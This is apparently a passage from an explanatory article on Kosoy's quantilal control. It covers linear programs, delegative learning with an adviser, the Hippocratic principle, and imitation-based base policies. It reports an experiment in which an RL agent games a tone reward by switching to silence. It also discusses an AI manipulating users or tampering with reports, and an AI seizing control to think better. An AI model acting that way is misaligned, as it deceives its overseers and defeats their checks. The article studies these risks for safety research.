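The corresponding result for optimal policies has a simpler proof, which *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) summarizes. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, one of them is optimal at any given λ, and the value of each is a rational function of λ. Therefore a single policy, called Blackwell optimal, is optimal for every λ close enough to 1.

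Quantilal policies randomize, so there are infinitely many candidates, and the best one can keep changing as λ approaches 1. In the variant where the agent sometimes starts in C, the quantilal policy chooses C with probability 0.279 at λ = 0.9 and 0.273 at λ = 0.99, and the probability continues to fall towards 3/11. No fixed policy is quantilal for all λ near 1, although the value is still a single rational function of λ there.

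This kind of convergence does not hold for every game against an adversary. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs an MDP with uncertain transition probabilities in which the worst-case values of two actions cross infinitely often as the discount factor approaches 1. The best action keeps switching, so no Blackwell optimal policy exists. In Kosoy's game, by contrast, a finite list of linear constraints limits the adversary, and QV can switch pieces only finitely often.

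### From the value to a policy

To act well, the agent has to mix B and C in the right proportions, and the program's values for QV and the worst penalty do not give those proportions. B and C are equally good against the penalties of 1.42 and 5.42, so an agent that simply maximized against them might always choose C. Its guaranteed payoff would then be −0.1, because the adversary could move the whole penalty onto C.

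Kosoy's first method finds quantilal policies by trial (Proposition 5). It forces the agent to take some action with at least a given probability and recomputes QV, which stays the same if some quantilal policy uses that action at least that often and falls otherwise. In the example, forcing C to have probability at least 0.5 lowers QV to 0.22, and a minimum of 0.25 lowers it to 0.38, but a minimum of 0.125 leaves it at 0.412. Each test halves the remaining interval, so twenty tests locate the largest minimum that leaves QV unchanged, 0.2, to within about one in a million. The method keeps this minimum and moves on to the next action. The resulting policy is within a chosen tolerance ε of the game's equilibrium, and the running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

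In the second post, Kosoy replaced the search with a single linear program that gives an exact answer. The unknowns are the state-action occupancies φ(s,a) and a number v. The program maximizes v under these constraints:

- Every φ(s,a) is at least zero, they sum to one, and they satisfy the balance equation. This makes them the occupancies of some policy.
- φ(s,a) = 0 in every state that the base policy never visits.
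- For every state s that the base policy does visit, v ≤ Σₜ,ₐ R(t)φ(t,a) − (η/Zσ(s)) Σₐ φ(s,a).

The last line has one constraint for each of the adversary's basic strategies, which put the entire penalty on one state. The largest v that satisfies them all is the worst-case payoff, so maximizing it gives QV. The policy follows by division:

π(a|s) = φ(s,a) / Σ_b φ(s,b).

If a state has zero occupancy, the agent never reaches it, and any action will do.

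In the example, the solution gives φ = 0.08 to choosing B from the start state and 0.02 to choosing C. Dividing by their sum, 0.1, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The occupancies of B and C are 0.72 and 0.18. Their constraints are both v ≤ 0.612 − 0.2, while those for A and the start state allow higher values of v. The adversary's best response to uncertainty about the agent mixes the two binding strategies, with weight 0.512 on penalizing B and 0.488 on penalizing C.

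The two linear programs are duals, so the constraints of one correspond to the unknowns of the other. The multipliers on the first program's value constraints, scaled by 1−λ, are the occupancies φ in the second. A solver that returns multipliers when it computes QV therefore also gives a quantilal policy, which makes the trial method unnecessary. If all the inputs are rational, there is a quantilal policy with rational probabilities.

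### Inputs and running time

Both programs require the proxy reward of every state, every transition probability, the starting distribution, λ, η and the base policy's occupancy of every state. If the base policy is stationary and its action probabilities are known, solving one set of linear equations gives the occupancies. If designers have only recordings of people at work, they have to estimate the occupancies, which is hardest for rare states. Overestimating how often people enter a dangerous state lets the agent visit it too often. When the agent does not know the transition probabilities, it faces a learning problem that these programs do not address.

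"Polynomial time" means that the running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of these inputs. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the size of a linear program has traditionally included the number of bits needed to write down its data. This affects quantilal control because the exact program contains the factor η/Zσ(s), which can have many digits when a state is rare.

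A strongly polynomial algorithm removes this dependence from the number of arithmetic operations. OpenAI released one for linear programming on 24 November 2026, in a group of results that the mathematician Gil Kalai describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). With this algorithm, the number of operations needed to compute an exact quantilal policy depends only on the number of states and actions.

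That number can still be enormous, for instance when the state has to record a long history, so the exact method suits models small enough to list in full. Ordinary MDP planning has the same difficulty, and Kosoy's result shows only that quantilization is not fundamentally harder.

For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues adjust the policy in small steps, each time computing the worst reward function for the current policy and moving the policy towards higher value under that reward. They prove that the shortfall from the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. A version with neural networks estimates the occupancies from experience. They tested it on Mountain Car and on Ant, a simulated walking robot, adding a penalized zone whose extent changed between training and testing. When the zone differed greatly from the one in training, the method did better than both a standard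 learning algorithm and training on a variety of rewards.

Their guarantee does not extend to Kosoy's game. They measure the adversary's changes to the reward with a family of norms indexed by a number p, and Kosoy's budget corresponds to a weighted version of p = 1, where the adversary concentrates its whole budget on one target. The convergence proof needs p above 1 so that the worst-case payoff varies smoothly with the policy. With Kosoy's penalty, a small change in the policy can shift the most over-occupied state from B to C, which abruptly changes the direction of improvement.

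## Quantilal control in Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

The linear programs work only if the agent already knows its environment. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, the first of Kosoy's two posts from April 2018, also takes the base policy as given and allows only finitely many states. Kosoy planned to relax all three assumptions by having the agent learn an unknown MDP, having a human adviser supply the base policy, and extending the method to continuous or partially observable environments.

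These plans became part of her learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she set out later that year. In it, she aims to state alignment guarantees as regret bounds. An agent's regret is how much more utility it would expect if it had known its environment from the start. If the utility function reflects what people want, proving a limit on regret also proves, to some extent, that the agent serves them. Kosoy wants proofs because people may get only one attempt at building a very capable AI, with little experience to go on.

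### Traps and the adviser

Traps can prevent such bounds. Kosoy's example is a panel with two buttons, one of which leads to heaven and the other to hell. The agent can find out which is which only by pressing one, and it goes to hell if it waits longer than a minute. If it presses button A with probability p and button B otherwise, it goes to hell with probability p in one of the two possible worlds and 1 − p in the other. No policy can keep the chance of hell below one half in both worlds. Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again.

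*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) makes neither assumption. In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent can hand any action over to an adviser. The adviser must never take an action that loses long-term value, and must have at least some fixed probability of taking a nearly optimal one. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the adviser would behave in it. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It takes the planned action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates and uses the adviser's action to narrow down the list. On the panel, the adviser would press a different button under each of the two hypotheses, so the agent lets the adviser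 press the button.

Kosoy proved that this agent's regret is at most a constant times (1−λ)^(1/4). This bound becomes ten times smaller only when the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1−λ), becomes 10,000 times longer. The expected number of delegations grows no faster than about the fourth root of the horizon, so the agent delegates a smaller share of its actions as the horizon grows.

The same bound holds if some states are corrupt, meaning neither the adviser nor the reward signal is reliable there, as long as the adviser never moves from an uncorrupted state into a corrupt one. Kosoy called this requirement unrealistic for people. It also rules out the application she cared about most, using AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes the adviser can already avoid them all.

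The agent's rule depends on this assumption because it treats anything the adviser might do as safe. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote an introduction to Kosoy's work, gives the example of an adviser who plays Russian roulette once and survives. A DRL agent might then sign the adviser up for repeated games. If advisers sometimes take risks, the agent needs a limit on how much more often it takes those risks than they do, which quantilal control provides.

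### Two uses for a limited deviation

Kosoy's agenda proposes using quantilal control to make corruption a matter of degree. The adviser would enter somewhat corrupt states at a low rate instead of never. The unknown penalty can represent degrees of corruption because it can be small in some states and large in others. The AI could then prevent a catastrophe if doing so did not require a high Rényi divergence from the adviser's policy, meaning a high occupancy ratio. Suppose the adviser spends a millionth of their discounted time in corrupt states. If preventing the catastrophe takes an occupancy ratio of 1,000, the AI spends at most a thousandth of its discounted time in them. If it takes a ratio of a million, the limit allows the AI to spend all its time in them.

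An AI can avoid traps by relying on an adviser, but humanity has so far avoided them without one. Kosoy's tentative explanation was that our environment is fairly forgiving. One person or a small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. She proposed to formalize this idea with quantilal control as well. The base policy would come from prior knowledge or an adviser, and the allowed divergence from it would depend on how rarely it is assumed to fall into traps. She expected a regret bound to follow.

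She also noted that the assumption of a safe base policy can be trivial. If some algorithm can learn to act well in a given class of environments, that algorithm is a base policy that avoids their traps. The assumption adds a restriction only if the base policy must meet a further condition, such as a limit on its computing power.

### Taylor's objections

Jessica Taylor, who invented quantilizers, asked why anyone should expect such an adviser to exist. She argued that to avoid catastrophic actions, the adviser would have to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its model of the world. Kosoy replied that people may act sensibly alone but not when they share control with an AI. Even if the AI did exactly what the adviser would have done, the adviser could not easily take over halfway, because the reasoning behind the earlier steps would be hidden inside the AI. She suggested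 that the adviser keep a "diary" of their reasoning, so that an AI that stays close to the adviser's behaviour would have to keep one too.

Taylor thought this dealt with only part of the problem. If the AI is in the middle of building a nuclear reactor, an adviser who does not understand reactors cannot safely take the next step. The AI could first write out its plan in the diary, but Taylor saw this as only another way of demanding transparency. Kosoy did not object to this description. She replied that designers would not need a separate technique for transparency, because the adviser would not build a reactor without reading an explanation of it, and so the AI would not either. She added the diary to her agenda as an idea that still needed formal analysis.

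A limit on occupancy gives some protection here that a limit on single actions does not. An adviser working alone would rarely end up beside a half-built reactor, so an agent with a low occupancy ratio would rarely be there either. The same limit would also prevent the agent from building reactors.

Taylor also disputed the account of how humanity avoids traps. Taylor argued that people dealt with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and have so far avoided nuclear war, by thinking about the dangers, and that nobody could have discovered the relevant science in one lifetime. Kosoy answered that by "learning" she meant only that the environment is unknown at first, and that each generation can build on earlier discoveries. She gave the ozone case little weight because no small group could have used those chemicals to destroy humanity, and governments acted only after some damage was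 visible. She suggested a more careful assumption, that the world has layers and safely exploring each one teaches an agent enough to explore the next.

Taylor doubted that our world is like that. She pointed out that an agent that samples hypotheses and assigns a 5% chance to nuclear war being beneficial would start a war 5% of the time. Kosoy expected a suitable algorithm to discard that hypothesis before acting on it. Taylor preferred to give up guarantees that cover a broad class of environments and look for an agent with good prior beliefs about our own. Kosoy worried that such agents can be paranoid. If an agent thinks that raising its left arm might send it to hell, it will never raise the arm and never find out that it was wrong.

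Taylor and Kosoy did not reach agreement, but they came close to describing the problem in the same way. Taylor listed features of the physical world that make traps avoidable, and Kosoy summarized several of them as a world in which mistakes are effectively reversible unless an agent applies too much "optimization power". She thought this term would probably mean divergence from a base policy, perhaps combined with limits on computation. Nuclear weapons remain a hard case for that view, because how often people fall into this trap depends on constant deliberate effort, and nobody could have estimated the rate from how people behaved before the weapons existed.

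### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a requirement that she called the Hippocratic principle: an AI should not make things worse than they would have been if the user had handled them alone. Let u be a possible world, weighted by the AI's beliefs. Let V_user(u) be the expected value of the outcome, as the user sees it, if the user acts alone until some stopping point, and V_AI(u) the same if the AI is running. The principle is that, for every stopping point,

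E[max(V_user(u) − V_AI(u), 0)] ≤ δ,

where δ is a small allowance. As in the definition of η, the maximum prevents gains from cancelling losses. If the AI gains 0.3 in one world and loses 0.1 in another, equally likely world, it comes out 0.1 ahead on average, but the left side is still 0.05.

An AI can satisfy the principle by always leaving the work to the user. To show that it can do better, Kosoy described a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, for a task that either succeeds or fails. The user regularly reports a timeline, which gives the chances of having succeeded or failed by various future times if the user carries on alone. The AI learns to predict the user's actions and reports. It then quantilizes over a short period, such as the next hour, with the user's policy for that period as the base distribution. The utility is the chance of eventual success that the user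 will report at the end of it.

The AI might raise this number by manipulating the user or tampering with the report. Kosoy counts any such corruption as a failure of the task. A user who reports a 0.1% chance of failing within the hour is therefore also reporting at most a 0.1% chance that their own behaviour will lead to corruption in that time. If the user's policy leads to corruption with probability ε and the quantilization fraction is φ, the AI's probability of corruption is at most ε/φ.

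Suppose the user, working alone, has a 30% chance of eventual success, and ε is 0.1%. In the worst case, every corrupted hour ends with a glowing report, so the corrupted hours all rank at the top. The table's third column gives invented figures for how well the selected hours turn out without corruption, and the last column multiplies these by the chance of avoiding corruption.

| Fraction φ | Highest chance of corruption | Chance of success if uncorrupted | Guaranteed chance of success |
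|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (user alone) | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 40% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 45% | 40.5% |
| 0.002 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

With φ at 0.1 or 0.01, the AI is sure to help on average, but with φ at 0.002 it might do harm. This assumes that uncorrupted users estimate their chances accurately and that the AI predicts them well. When the hour is over, if the user still does not expect to fail soon, the AI can repeat the procedure with the new timeline.

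The short period is essential. Over the whole task, this user expects to fail 70% of the time, so the reports only show that ε is at most 70%. With φ = 0.1, the bound would be 700%. People tend to want help with tasks they would probably fail at, but they seldom expect to fail within the hour.

Kosoy called quantilization "only an existence proof" here. The AI she had in mind maximizes expected utility subject to the Hippocratic principle, and quantilizing is one way to show that the AI can improve on the user without breaking the principle. If the AI can also assume that the user is roughly rational, it may find better strategies.

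### Quantilizing again and again

The worry about repeated quantilization applies to this protocol too. A commenter on Byrnes's introduction was happy with a quantilizer that behaves like a slightly lucky human, but expected one that optimizes harder or quantilizes repeatedly to be an unaligned intelligence that happens to choose human-like actions because they serve its purposes. In a discussion of the protocol itself, a critic imagined an AI whose goal is to turn off the stars until the universe is colder. Each of its steps might look like something a person could do, but together they would still achieve that goal.

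Kosoy replied that in each period the AI in her protocol aims only for a state that the user will rate highly at the end of that period, rather than pursuing a fixed long-term goal in small steps. The next period starts from the user's new judgement. The critic accepted this but remarked that it "puts a lot of weight on these estimates". The risk of corruption also accumulates over many periods. With a 1% risk in each period, the total risk over a hundred periods could be as high as 63%. The AI takes each further step only if the guaranteed gain exceeds the added risk, but that calculation also relies on the user's reports.

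In chess, for example, such an AI would repeatedly steer towards positions that the user recognizes as good but could reach alone only by luck. Kosoy expected it to play much better than the user but worse than an unrestricted program. She conceded that such an AI might not compete with an unaligned AI that had no such limits, though she thought it might be good enough.

Byrnes had a different doubt. The AI has to foresee the results of the user's actions better than the user can, and he suspected that a system able to do this would have to plan its own thinking. It might then try to gain control to think better, before the quantilizing step. Kosoy agreed that such planning is necessary and said she was working on a formal model of it.

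### A base policy learned by imitation

All of these proposals require the AI to learn the base policy by watching people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a careful imitation can be a poor base policy. A careful imitator is uncertain how people would act in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take, and an agent that maximizes reward can exploit this.

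Cohen and colleagues measure deviation by the KL divergence, which is the average, under the agent's policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base policy's. Their base policy is an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and favours those with short programs. Every hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that the demonstrator will pursue nearly maximal reward. Until the event occurs, the data fit both equally well. If the variant's extra instructions take 20 bits, it keeps at least 1/2²⁰ of the original's weight, about a millionth. An agent that switches to the reward-seeking policy after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits over its whole remaining lifetime.

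More demonstrations hardly help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as demonstrations accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem concerns KL divergence, but its argument partly carries over to Kosoy's occupancy ratio. The argument shows that no course of action is more than about a million times as likely under the reward-seeking policy as under the imitator, so the occupancy ratio is also at most about a million. A 20-bit limit on KL divergence lets the agent switch to the reward-seeking policy every time. A cap of 10 on the occupancy ratio is far stricter, because the agent can then do what the imitator does by mistake at most ten times as often as the imitator does.

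Keeping an agent close to the imitator, by any measure of distance, does not remove the imitator's own mistakes. Suppose people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it once in a thousand times. An agent that copies the imitator has an occupancy ratio of exactly 1, and it presses the button just as often. Kosoy's guarantee still holds with the imitator as the base policy, but only if designers set η from the errors in the proxy reward under the imitator's behaviour. These errors may be much larger than those under the behaviour of real people.

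Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, it used much of its budget early to switch to empty messages, after which staying silent used almost none. The student then fell silent too, and the reward model gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent managed the switch only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

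A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. Typical quantilizers stay much closer to their base. With q = 0.1, the largest ratio is 10, or 2.3 nats. The experiment does not test the whole theorem, because silence is a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

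Their remedy resembles DRL. The imitator keeps a set of its most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives both 0.5, the imitator uses 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. As long as the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never overstates how likely the person is to take an action. A policy that stays within a limit on KL divergence or on the largest probability ratio relative to the imitator therefore also stays within that limit relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently.

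Kosoy's agenda raises the opposite difficulty. An AI with a very detailed model of the adviser might predict each action with near certainty, and a quantilizer would then have nothing to choose from. She suggested taking the adviser's probabilities from a coarser model. That would give the quantilizer room to improve on the adviser, but a coarse model is also more likely to assign probability to actions the adviser would never take.

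### Regret bounds after 2018

Kosoy's 2019 DRL paper still assumes an adviser who avoids traps completely. Her Hippocratic protocol allows for an adviser who sometimes fails, but she presented it as an outline, without a regret bound.

Much of Kosoy's later theory concerns infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel. The real world is too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe in full, so infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be a set of possible environments, which fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across the set. This is the same worst-case reasoning as in quantilal control, except that the adversary chooses an environment instead of a penalty. In her master's thesis, Kosoy analyses regret for an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits. In these problems, each choice brings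 an immediate payoff and has no effect on later situations. Traps therefore cannot arise, and the agent does not need a base policy for protection.
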